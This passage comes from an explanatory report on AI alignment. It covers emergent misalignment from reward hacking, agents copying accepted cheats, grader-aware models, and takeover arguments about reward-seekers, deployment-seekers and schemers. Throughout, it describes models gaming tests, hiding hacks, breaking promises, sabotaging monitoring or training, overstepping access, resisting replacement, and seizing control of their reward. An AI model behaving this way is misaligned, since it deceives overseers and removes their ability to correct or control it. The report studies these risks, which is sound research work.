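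| Test | Hacks described in the instructions: four of the most misaligned runs | Hacks described in synthetic documents: all four runs that learned to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues | 1.2–2.1% | 2.1–3.5% |
| Questions about alignment | 1.0–3.5% | 1.5–7.5% |
| Disrupting the monitoring system | 1–18% | 4–15% |
| Framing the colleague | 4–27% | 15–65% |
| Average of all six tests | 4.0–6.4% | 5.7–12.8% |

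The framing test accounts for most of the increase in the runs with synthetic documents. The run that reached 65% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a comparison model trained without the hacks had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Golechha and colleagues concluded that hacking was consistent but emergent misalignment was not. They also couldn't clearly reproduce the benefit of inoculation. In their experiment with six versions of the instructions, inoculated models had the highest rates on the monitoring and framing tests.

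Yudelson and Ivanov found an even weaker effect. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of hackable programming tasks without telling them about any hacks. The models found hacks themselves, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. After training, they also hacked unfamiliar tasks more often. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, apart from some failures on the monitoring test that Kimi had already shown before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by adding instructions that condemned hacking in extreme terms. Hacking fell briefly and then returned, but the models otherwise behaved well, unlike Anthropic's model under strict warnings.

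One possible reason for the difference is that synthetic documents teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character, whereas a model that discovers many hacks separately may just acquire a set of tricks. This can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's model also became misaligned when it learned of the hacks from its instructions, although instructions may work in a similar way to documents. The choice of models doesn't fully explain it either, since both Kimi and GPT-OSS became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour. Their reward-hacking training may also have been too short or too narrow. A commenter on their post said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed and gone unpublished. If so, published results overstate how often this happens.

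The positive results therefore show that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to sabotage, but not that it usually does. All of them also involved telling the model about the hacks in some way.

### A character or a goal?

Even when misconduct appears, it may not reflect a lasting pursuit of influence. Each test gives the model a motive and an opportunity, and covers only one episode. A model that has adopted a villain's character might frame a colleague in that episode without any plan that continues beyond it.

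Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model's character can depend on small details of the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked it to format them as Python strings, which resembled the insecure examples. Anthropic's model similarly behaved well in chat and badly in programming tasks. A system with a stable plan to gain power would have no obvious reason to drop it when the formatting changes, though a schemer might choose to behave well wherever it expects a test.

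There is weak evidence that models in these experiments behave better when told they are being tested. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned model that it was in an evaluation, its misconduct fell more than when they told it to behave well. They tested this on only two models and were not confident in the effect.

Inoculated models can also retain a hidden bad character. Dubiński and colleagues brought misalignment back with the inoculation prompt, and even with a prompt of similar form but opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model generated its own training examples, as it does in reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, one model inoculated with the English instruction gave misaligned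 answers to 32% of unrelated questions when that instruction returned, compared with 0.1% for the new-token version. For Taylor's reward-hacking examples, the figures were 14.7% and 1.6%, but the model had already scored 12% under the English instruction before any training. Africa and Holmes concluded that their method hides the unwanted behaviour rather than deleting it.

A milder form of concealment occurs when a model's written reasoning leaves out the hack in its code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models that learned to hack. Two hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, and the other two hid or disguised almost all of them, although no reward favoured concealment. This need not be deceit, since Golechha and colleagues saw a similar mismatch and suggested that the models may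 have memorized the hack, which would leave little reasoning to report.

Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a production model it gave to a small group of customers in April 2026, is also mixed. Anthropic distinguishes *direct* misalignment, in which training rewards the same misconduct that later appears, from *emergent* misalignment, in which rewarded misconduct generalizes to another kind. In *proxy* misalignment, the model generalizes badly from examples that each look harmless. These categories allow for the combined chain that the pairing leaves out. Anthropic also lists harmful power-seeking as a possible result of both direct and proxy misalignment.

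Mythos Preview sometimes got around obstacles to a task in ways its operators would not have wanted. It behaved in loosely similar ways during training, such as gaining more access to its working environment when something blocked it. Anthropic thought that rewarded hacks may have contributed, but attributed the behaviour mainly to accidental misgeneralization. Anthropic saw no sign of coherent hidden goals, and reported that small changes to its production training do not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It was less confident that this last finding applies to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in its 2025 study. Anthropic used inoculation prompting as a backup during training, so the absence of worse behaviour doesn't show what the remaining reward errors would have caused without it.

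### Cheating picked up from teammates

In the experiments described so far, training changed the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that cheating can also spread between AI agents while people are using them, without any change to the models' parameters. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, along with a rule against special-casing the tests and an instruction to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

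Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' previous submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Once a teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

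Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may just show the agent a method that works. Experiments that changed only the label support the permission explanation. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, which suggests that the method matters too. Both explanations could be true, since every correct program failed the test and a teammate's cheat was the only working example.

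The habit of cheating did not carry over reliably. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but no agent in those networks cheated on a second problem.

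Neither half of the pairing covers this easily. The automatic check approved bad work, as a faulty reward would, but it changed no parameters, so it was not a training objective. One could instead call the case an inner failure, in which models that learned to follow rules generalized to following whatever their group accepts. The feedback test would support that label only if the models' earlier training had never rewarded this kind of cheating, and Vaid's experiments don't show whether it had. His evidence is also limited to cheating on tests, so it doesn't show agents passing on sabotage or a desire for influence.

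Earlier training probably matters, because models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models depends on the setting. When Hu and colleagues gave models ten examples of code written by an agent that had learned to hack in training, the older Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did.

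In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a faulty training reward produces the first hacking agent, and other agents copy it without further training. A faulty check could also introduce errors into later training. If developers train models on work that the check wrongly accepted, those models could generalize from its mistakes as Anthropic's models did. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

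## Systems that pursue reward or selection itself

Some models that cheat on programming tests have probably learned only a handful of tricks. Others may have learned to work out what the scorer will accept and aim for that, whatever the task. Such a system is a reward-seeker, meaning that it treats the task as a means to getting reward. A reward-seeker will work honestly if honest work earns the most reward.

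Reward-seekers fit both of Christiano's stories, so they belong in both columns of the table that crosses causes with behaviour. Reward stands in for what the developers want, so a system that pursues it is gaming a proxy. But people and computers produce the reward, and a system that controlled them could give itself as much as it liked. This is how Christiano thought the first story could gradually turn into the second.

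### The training game

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) argued that the most straightforward way to build very powerful AI would probably end in an AI takeover. In her example, a company called Magma trains a model, Alex, to do research from a computer, as a human scientist would. Alex first learns to predict text and images and to imitate people. Magma then trains it by reward on many kinds of task, with people judging much of its work.

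The argument has three assumptions:

- Magma keeps building more powerful models and doesn't stop before they could defeat humanity.
- This kind of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself.
- Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra thought the assumption about training was plausible. She didn't believe the other two, but adopted them to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort.

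A model this capable would know that it was in training and a good deal about the people scoring it, who make systematic mistakes. Cotra writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have earned more reward by lying about the Earth's motion around the Sun. A model that exploits such mistakes outscores one that is always honest, as in Byrnes's argument about undetected lies, but the two would tie if the raters made no exploitable mistakes.

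Cotra calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible, including on safety tests, and deceives people when that increases its reward. More careful raters would change which deceptions are rewarded, and staged temptations would teach Alex to tell when a temptation is staged. Cotra thinks neither would make Alex give up the strategy.

While Alex is in the lab, this does limited damage. After Magma deploys it, many copies speed up research until people can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra argues that Alex can then get the most reward by taking control of it. If Alex cares about a number in a data centre, it can seize the data centre. If it cares about the number that certain people enter, it can take them hostage. If it cares about their good opinion, it can fake everything they see. She stresses that Alex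 would be generalizing *well*, by applying what it learned in training to new surroundings.

She expects much the same if Alex wants something other than reward, since most goals are easier to pursue without human control. Alex might even want to help people. But it could have kept that goal through training only by playing the training game too, so its high score would not be evidence that it wants to help people.

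The argument does not address how far ahead Alex would seek reward. Magma trains Alex to maximize reward up to the end of the current episode, the stretch of work that shares a reward. Alex would have reason to seize a data centre to keep rewards high forever only if it could do so within an episode, or if it had come to care about reward beyond the episode, which training never encouraged. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, similarly argues that a system rewarded after one small piece of work has no time to disempower anyone, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough.

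### The thermometer and the room

Cotra's argument relies on raters making mistakes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could seize control of its reward even if every reward it had received was accurate.

Suppose an agent gets reward for keeping a room warm, and a thermometer reports the temperature. The rewards fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the room's temperature and the hypothesis that it depends on the thermometer's reading. The agent can test these by holding a flame to the thermometer while the room stays cold. If the reward goes up, the room hypothesis is wrong. But no experiment can refute the reading hypothesis, because the reward always follows the reading.

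Some invented numbers show when the experiment is worthwhile. Honest heating earns 0.9 a day. Rigging the thermometer earns 1 a day if the reading counts and nothing if the room counts. If the agent gives the reading hypothesis a probability *q*, a one-day experiment costs it 0.9 − *q* on average. If the reading does count, the agent then gains an extra 0.1 on each of the following *N* days. It should run the experiment when

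$$0.1\,q\,N > 0.9 - q$$

With *q* at 10%, the experiment is worthwhile if the agent plans more than 80 days ahead. If *q* is one in ten thousand, the agent would have to plan almost 250 years ahead.

Most of the paper's assumptions appear in this calculation. The agent must plan over the long term in an unfamiliar environment, so that *N* is large, and have no strong bias towards the intended goal, so that *q* isn't tiny. It must also be at least as good as a person at thinking of possible goals, seek information rationally, and lose little by experimenting. The argument that tampering leads to catastrophe also assumes that an agent with enough options can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible.

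Cohen expects exceptions. For example, he thinks even an extremely advanced chess-playing agent would probably be certain that it has to win at chess to get reward, so it would have no reason to test anything else.

The catastrophe would come from competition for resources. An agent can always make its control over its reward slightly more secure by using more energy, and people need some of that energy to live. The paper's authors concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. DeepMind's reviewers thought the argument about energy was underdeveloped and asked why the agent wouldn't settle for less than all the energy available.

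### Models that think about their graders

Since 2026 there has been direct evidence that real models act on their beliefs about the grader, the process that scores their work. This evidence is hard to collect because models that follow the grader and models that follow their developers behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The more the copies' behaviour differs in line with what each believes the grader rewards, the more the model is following the grader.

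The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from training that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can't complete the task without that tool. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
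|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behavior with the documents showed that it would mostly stop if it thought the grader wanted honesty.

Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. On coding tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that a separate team had trained to hack shifted by 86. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 shifted far less.

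The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader was checking for even numbers, and the model answered 4. The account also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

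People disagree about what a model's written thoughts about grading reveal. A critic in the discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objected that any capable model will consider what process produced its input, so it is unclear what would count as stepping outside a scenario. The experiments with changed beliefs partly address this objection, because they measure what models do as well as what they write.

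They don't show why a model follows the grader, though. As Højmark and colleagues point out, it might want approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. Reading its reasoning may not settle the question. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, a model's reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning about reward that fits nearly any interpretation. Its author doubted that this particular model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, but only because it was not yet capable of long tasks.

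### Three motives, one score

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to organize these possibilities. It treats training as a process that selects "cognitive patterns", the habits of thought that drive a system's behaviour, and asks which patterns act in ways that get themselves selected. Good performance brings reward, reward helps a pattern survive into deployment, and deployment can bring lasting power. Systems can differ in which of these results they want:

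- A reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode.
- A deployment-seeker wants to be the system that people end up using, and would give up reward for that. Redwood Research calls it a "deployment influence-seeker".
- A schemer has some long-term goal that would benefit from lasting power. It values reward and deployment only as means.

Redwood Research groups reward-seekers and deployment-seekers as fitness-seekers, because both aim to be selected, or to achieve something that leads directly to selection. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the model's authors, a collection of narrower habits, such as flattering users and special-casing tests, could produce the same behaviour in training.

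Suppose a company trains programming assistants on 1,000 tasks, each worth one point if the program passes an automatic check. Every assistant can solve 900 of them properly. On another 60, a flaw in the check lets a fake solution pass, and none can pass the last 40. A reward-seeker fakes the 60 because each is worth a point. A deployment-seeker fakes them because training might otherwise replace it with one that scores higher. A schemer fakes them for that reason too, since it can't pursue its long-term goal if training removes it.

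All three score 960. An honest assistant scores 900, so training favours the three over it, but can't favour one of the three over another. As in CoinRun, more tasks of the same kind wouldn't change this. If the company used inoculation prompting and permitted the fakes, an honest assistant could use them too, and all four would score 960.

They diverge when their goals call for different actions. Redwood Research's two essays on fitness-seekers suggest roughly these choices for idealized versions of each:

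| Situation | Reward-seeker | Deployment-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company honestly offers it control of its own reward, but may withdraw it if it accepts | Sets its reward to the maximum | Declines, to stay in use | Declines, to keep its chance of power |
| It has to report on a copy of itself that is breaking the rules | Reports the copy if that earns reward | May stay silent, in case the company withdraws every copy | Stays silent, because the copy shares its goal |
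| It can secretly sabotage the training of a future model | Gains nothing | Probably gains nothing | May do it for the sake of its long-term goal |

The honest offer exposes the reward-seeker only if it believes the offer. It might suspect that the company will interrupt the test and train against whatever it does.

Real systems would probably have mixed motives, which affects some of these situations more than others. A reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would still accept the offer, because the immediate reward is so large. But it might also sabotage the future model, since it would lose little reward by doing so.

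The company can't use training feedback to tell the three assistants apart either, because all three received the same feedback. The feedback test classifies all three as reward errors because the check approved 60 fakes. If the check were perfect, all three would score 900 by honest work, and any later misconduct would count as goal misgeneralization. In both cases, the company could know the cause of the misconduct without knowing whether the system wants a high score this week or power in 20 years.

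### Which motive is more likely

Redwood Research gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers more than schemers, which is that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning. It has to seek reward because doing so serves its long-term goal, and stop when it no longer does. During training, seeking reward always serves the goal, so the part about stopping is never useful and might fade or never develop. A schemer could even become a deployment-seeker by "forgetting" why it wanted to be selected.

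Redwood Research concedes that a deployment-seeker's readiness to give up reward could weaken in the same way, so the argument doesn't favour deployment-seekers over schemers. Hubinger accepts that a schemer's extra step uses some computation. But he expects the training of larger models to favour simplicity over speed, and thinks a schemer's goal could be the simplest long-term goal available.

Models may do some of the reasoning a schemer would need. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. A system that cared only about the current reward would have no use for this reasoning, but a deployment-seeker or schemer would. Considering the effect is still far from acting on it to serve a hidden goal.

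Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, makes the same objection to Cotra's argument as to Byrnes's, that training tasks are short. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he agreed that developers could easily train models to deceive by accident. But he expected reinforcement learning to use tasks of a week or a month at most, not a year. He said the default prediction should therefore be a system that takes every opportunity to get a high score by the end of that period, not one with a goal ambitious enough to motivate a takeover. He still considers the danger plausible, because deception learned on short tasks might generalize to long ones. He spoke for himself, not for Google. Wiblin, the host, said they recorded the conversation in December 2025, so Shah's estimate of task lengths is a year old.

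If Shah is right about the default, the gap in Cotra's argument is serious, and Cohen's agent would rarely plan far enough ahead to make its experiment worthwhile. But short tasks don't rule out long-term goals, as the trading company example showed. A goal may even be easier to learn without a deadline than with one. Developers may also look for training methods that turn short-term feedback into long-term planning.

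Developers' actions after training could also favour longer-term motives. A company that discovers a reward-seeker will probably train against the behaviour that exposed it. Redwood Research expects repeated rounds of this to leave reward-seekers that hide their motive, deployment-seekers and schemers, all of which are harder to detect. Cotra similarly predicted that if Magma punished Alex for a failed attempt to seize control, Alex would learn to be more patient.

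Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes several ways motives could also change while people are using a system. A reward-seeker might realize that nobody is scoring it any more and have to work out what it wants instead. One copy might receive a very ambitious assignment, or cover up a mistake and then have to hide the cover-up. A copy with a long-term goal also has a reason to recruit others through shared notes or memory, unlike one that only wants reward on its current task. A goal that arose only once could therefore spread, perhaps the way cheating did among Vaid's agents.

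The behavioral selection model leaves out this kind of change, though the follow-up acknowledges that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. If so, something that happened after training may have caused a system's influence-seeking, and neither outer nor inner misalignment obviously describes such a case.

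## Why the same failure can be sorted under either problem

Whether a failure is an exception to the pairing depends on whether its cause counts as outer or inner misalignment. This report has so far used the feedback test to decide this, but researchers also use other tests, and some of the exceptions fit the pairing under those tests.

### A quiz with inconsistent answers

In 2022 Rohin Shah gave a quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. He described two failures and asked whether each was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. Both involve a system like the one in the merge-button story, which writes pull requests (proposed changes to software) and gets a reward whenever programmers merge one.

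- In the first description, the programmers always judge correctly during training. Once the system is in use, it builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that add useless print statements.
- In the second description, the programmers also judge correctly. But the system noticed that it was in training and wrote useful changes to make people think it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

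A majority called the first failure outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner. These answers conflict, because the second description only adds detail to the first. If the added detail makes the failure clearly inner, the first could be inner or ambiguous, but not clearly outer.

Perhaps people filled in the missing detail with whatever they thought likely. Suppose *d* is the probability that a system that ends up building farms planned them during training. If every system that planned them is an inner failure, the probability that the first failure is outer is at most 1 − *d*, so "outer" can be the better guess only if *d* is below one half. One reader reported reasoning roughly like this. Shah doubted that this explained the answers, because he expected most people who read the first description to find such planning reasonably likely.

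The answers best fit the explanation that people classify a failure by how it is described. They call it "outer" when the description covers only the training process, and "inner" when it covers the system's reasoning. This might also explain part of the pairing's appeal, since Christiano describes Part I mostly in terms of the measures people choose and Part II mostly in terms of what the systems seek. But the poll was small and informal, and the researchers quickly changed their minds when they discussed it, so it is better evidence about snap judgements than about considered ones.

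### Three ways to sort a failure

Shah then set out three more careful ways to sort failures. Each yields consistent answers to the quiz, but only after someone makes a choice the definition leaves open.

*Sorting by objective* compares what the designers want, the objective they build into training, and the objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the first two is outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is inner misalignment. If the built-in objective for the pull requests is "how useful a programmer judges the change to be", the farms are an inner failure. If it is "whether a programmer merges the change", they are an outer failure, because the farms produce plenty of merges. The two objectives matched on every change in training, so choosing between them means deciding what reward people *would* have given on the farms. CoinRun doesn't have this problem,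 because its reward is a program that anyone can run on a new level.

The post *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes a similar difficulty with AI systems built for narrow tasks. In its example, developers reward a system for answering questions correctly, and it kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. This looks like an outer failure because a reward that penalized kidnapping would have prevented it. But it seems odd to expect a reward for answering questions to cover kidnapping, which suggests an inner failure. The post proposes deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the training process. That settles the label for one developer, but another could reasonably divide the responsibilities differently and give the same failure the other label.

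*Sorting by training feedback* is the test used so far. It doesn't depend on hypothetical rewards for new situations, but someone has to decide what counts as good feedback. If feedback only has to judge outputs correctly, both quiz failures are inner misalignment, since the programmers merged only useful changes. If good feedback must also withhold reward from good outputs chosen for bad reasons, the planning system received rewards it should not have, and its failure is outer misalignment. The first failure could then be either kind, because its description leaves out the system's reasons.

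The stricter standard may become more practical if developers learn to base rewards on what happens inside a network. Richard Ngo points out in *Outer vs inner misalignment* that more failures would then count as outer. He welcomes this, because a failure that developers can trace to a reward is easier to see and fix.

*Sorting by root cause* means deciding whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were primarily responsible. Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner if the biases were so strong that hardly any change would have helped. He also applies this measure to a system's goals, which he defines as internal representations of outcomes that closely track how the system values them. A system that has learned no goals is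 then neither aligned nor misaligned.

Shah considers root causes an improvement for intuitive thinking, but notes that many failures don't have a single root cause. Anthropic's model that went from faking tests to sabotage is an example. Closing the loopholes prevented the sabotage, but so did permitting the hacks and leaving the reward unchanged.

Ngo's most speculative version concerns systems that keep learning while people use them. Suppose it takes 1,000 corrections to change a system's bad goal. If the system would need a year to do serious harm, better feedback could fix the goal in time, so a catastrophe would count as an outer failure. If the system could disable human control in ten actions, even excellent feedback would come too late, so a catastrophe caused by the same goal would not count as an outer failure in this sense. The label therefore depends on how fast the system can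 act as well as on how it learned its goal.

### A seized scoring channel

The choice of objective matters most when a system can interfere with its own scoring. Suppose a system earns 1 in each period by serving its users. Alternatively, it can seize the channel that carries its scores and register 100 in each period while doing no work. It serves for five periods of training, and then its developers put it to use for another five:

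| What the system does over ten periods | Total the designers would have scored | Total the channel registers |
|---|---|---|
| Serves throughout | 10 | 10 |
| Serves for five periods, then seizes the channel | 5 | 505 |

Seizing the channel is an inner failure if the objective is what the designers would have scored, because doing so halves the total and the system is therefore not pursuing the objective. If the objective is instead whatever the physical channel registers, the failure is outer, because the system is following the best possible policy for that objective.

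Both verdicts describe the same system. The training results don't settle which verdict is correct, because both policies had earned 5 by the time training ended. If we judge the training feedback by outputs alone, all of it was right, so the failure is inner. As with Cohen's agent, the failure would have been outer if the seizure had happened during training.

The physical reading also has a strange consequence. In an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Alex Turner argues that on this reading no reward for an agent with enough options is outer-aligned. Whatever device produces the score, an agent can raise the score further by altering the device. Penalties for tampering only delay the problem. If the designers deduct 1,000 points at the moment of seizure, seizing still wins over *n* remaining periods when

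$$100n - 1000 > n$$

which is true from the eleventh period on. Calling a failure "outer" in this sense reveals little about the reward, since every other reward would have the same flaw.

A reply to *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests limiting this by requiring a reward to be safe only for the particular AI that will maximize it, given what that AI can do. If a failed seizure leaves the system with no reward from then on, an attempt raises expected reward only when its chance of success exceeds 1%. The same channel would therefore be outer-aligned for a weak system and misaligned for a strong one. The standard is sensible for designing rewards, but it makes the cause of a failure depend on the system's abilities as well as its training.

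Steven Byrnes describes a related catch-22 in *The technical alignment problem*, which he revised in January 2026. He considers a system that judges plans by a learned estimate of the reward they will bring. If the estimate is perfectly accurate, the system will rate hacking the reward as an excellent plan. If it is inaccurate, the system is inner-misaligned by definition. Better inner alignment can therefore make the system more dangerous. Byrnes recommends setting aside the inner/outer distinction in this case and asking whether each update to the estimate brings it closer to what the designers intended.

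His own labels for this behaviour vary. In that chapter, he lists a system's attraction to controlling its own reward as an inner alignment problem, because "I like reward" fits any history of rewards. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he includes it in specification gaming, which he treats as nearly a synonym for outer misalignment. Ngo puts tampering in a third category instead. He doesn't expect tampering to be a key reason systems learn bad goals, because he thinks a system would normally have to be misaligned already to try something so complicated.

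### Optimal on which data?

Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth disagreed in 2020 about a definition that seems to avoid these problems. It asks whether all of the best possible policies for an objective are aligned with what people want. If some of them aren't, the objective has an outer alignment problem. The best policies are those that satisfy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

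where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at time *t* and *D* is the data over which one takes the average. The disagreement turned out to depend largely on *D*.

In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth judges a policy by its average score on the training data. Suppose training produces a malicious policy. If that policy is optimal on the training data, the failure is outer, because the objective and the training environment did not rule it out. If it is not optimal, the failure is inner, because the training algorithm did not find the best policy. Wentworth concludes that once outer alignment holds, inner alignment can fail only through imperfect optimization.

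Wentworth takes his example from evolution. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so a desire for birth control did not reduce their number of offspring, and he called it an outer failure. Masturbation was available to them and presumably wasted a little effort, so better optimization would have removed it, which makes it an inner failure. By the same reasoning, a schemer that behaves perfectly in training is an *outer* failure.

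Hubinger reached the opposite conclusion about schemers. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he calls an objective outer-aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. That data includes whatever the model encounters in use. A schemer must eventually misbehave on some of it, so it doesn't perform optimally, and he therefore classifies deception as an inner alignment problem.

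In CoinRun, the classification depends on this choice. On the training levels, an agent that ignores the coin scores as well as one that pursues it, so it is one of the optimal policies there and counts as an outer failure for Wentworth. On levels with the coin elsewhere, it scores worse than an agent that collects the coin, so the reward is not at fault under Hubinger's definition. Strictly speaking, he would call the failure "inner" only if the agent uses an explicit objective to search for plans. Otherwise, he would call it a failure of "objective robustness".

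Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition would turn practically every problem in deployment into an outer one. Training can't include every dangerous situation, and any situation it leaves out could be blamed on the training setup. Wentworth replied that training doesn't have to match the real world exactly, as long as it produces systems that cope with the differences that matter. After further discussion, he added an update that treats errors of generalization separately and restates his argument as

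$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalization error} + \text{full optimization} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alignment}$$

This narrowed the dispute over terminology, but his substantive point still holds. Generalization can go wrong whether or not a system runs an internal search, so the failures that strictly require an inner optimizer are a much smaller group than the failures people call inner misalignment.

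Including all data creates a different problem. Another participant mentioned a reward program that mistakenly gives 100 points for walking on lava. If the agent never sees lava in training, the mistake can't affect what it learns. But the objective is still not outer-aligned on Hubinger's definition, because the highest-scoring policy would head for the lava. If the agent later walks onto lava, correcting the program would not have prevented that.

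Hubinger also conceded that a reward may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then "starts breaking down as a concept". A seized scoring channel is probably such a case, since it is unclear what the correct score is once nobody legitimate is giving scores.

### Where the distinction still works

Byrnes has the best defence of the two terms. If a reward depends only on outward behaviour, a system can end up with the wrong motive because it was rewarded when it did the wrong thing, which he calls an outer failure, or when it did the right thing for the wrong reason, which he calls an inner failure. He classified both of Shah's quiz scenarios as inner because the programmers never rewarded a bad change.

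If training rewarded the system for doing the wrong thing, a more accurate reward would help. If the reward already matched the desired behaviour exactly, replacing it with another reward based on behaviour would probably make matters worse. The developer should then look for another fix, perhaps in the training environment.

Byrnes himself acknowledges limits to the defence in *The technical alignment problem*, where he says the categories sometimes break down when rewards also depend on a system's thoughts. He thinks such rewards are the only hope for the human-like AI he studies, so the distinction is clearest for rewards that don't depend on thoughts, which he wants developers to abandon. He also uses the terms for somewhat different gaps than *Risks from Learned Optimization* did. For Byrnes, inner alignment is a match between the reward and the system's learned estimate of future reward,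 and it does not require a second optimizer found by training.

Shah accepts that some failures are easy to sort. The boat that circles for green blocks is specification gaming, and CoinRun is goal misgeneralization. But he advises against sorting arbitrary failures, and thinks the distinction is more useful for structuring a plan. In such a plan, developers choose a standard for good feedback and build a process that meets it, which roughly corresponds to outer alignment. They then look for new situations where the system would still act badly and correct those problems, which roughly corresponds to inner alignment. He would still rather talk about "feedback quality" and "data distribution", because the older terms mislead people.

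Christiano uses the terms in a similar way. In an interview that Turner quotes, he said that in general he doesn't think one can look at a system and call one part outer alignment and another part inner alignment. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan in which developers find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it.

A plan for preventing a failure can differ from a diagnosis of its cause. The reply to *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* points out that developers can defend against inner misalignment without solving inner alignment, for example by restricting what an untrusted system can do. For diagnosis, the reply defines outer misalignment as catastrophe that results from problematic rewards, and inner misalignment as catastrophe that happens whether or not the rewards were problematic. These definitions put both Part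 I and Cotra's takeover story on the outer side, whereas DeepMind's reviewers had placed Cotra's story under both causes.

### Must a reward resemble the goal?

Turner thinks the plan itself is a mistake. Developers would have to write an objective that stays safe when a very capable system maximizes it, and then give the system that objective as its only goal. He considers both tasks extremely hard and unnecessary.

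He compares a reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and what matters is the mind that results. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want lifted paws for their own sake, but the treat moves the dog towards standing. Judging the treat only by how well it represents the final goal would miss why it works.

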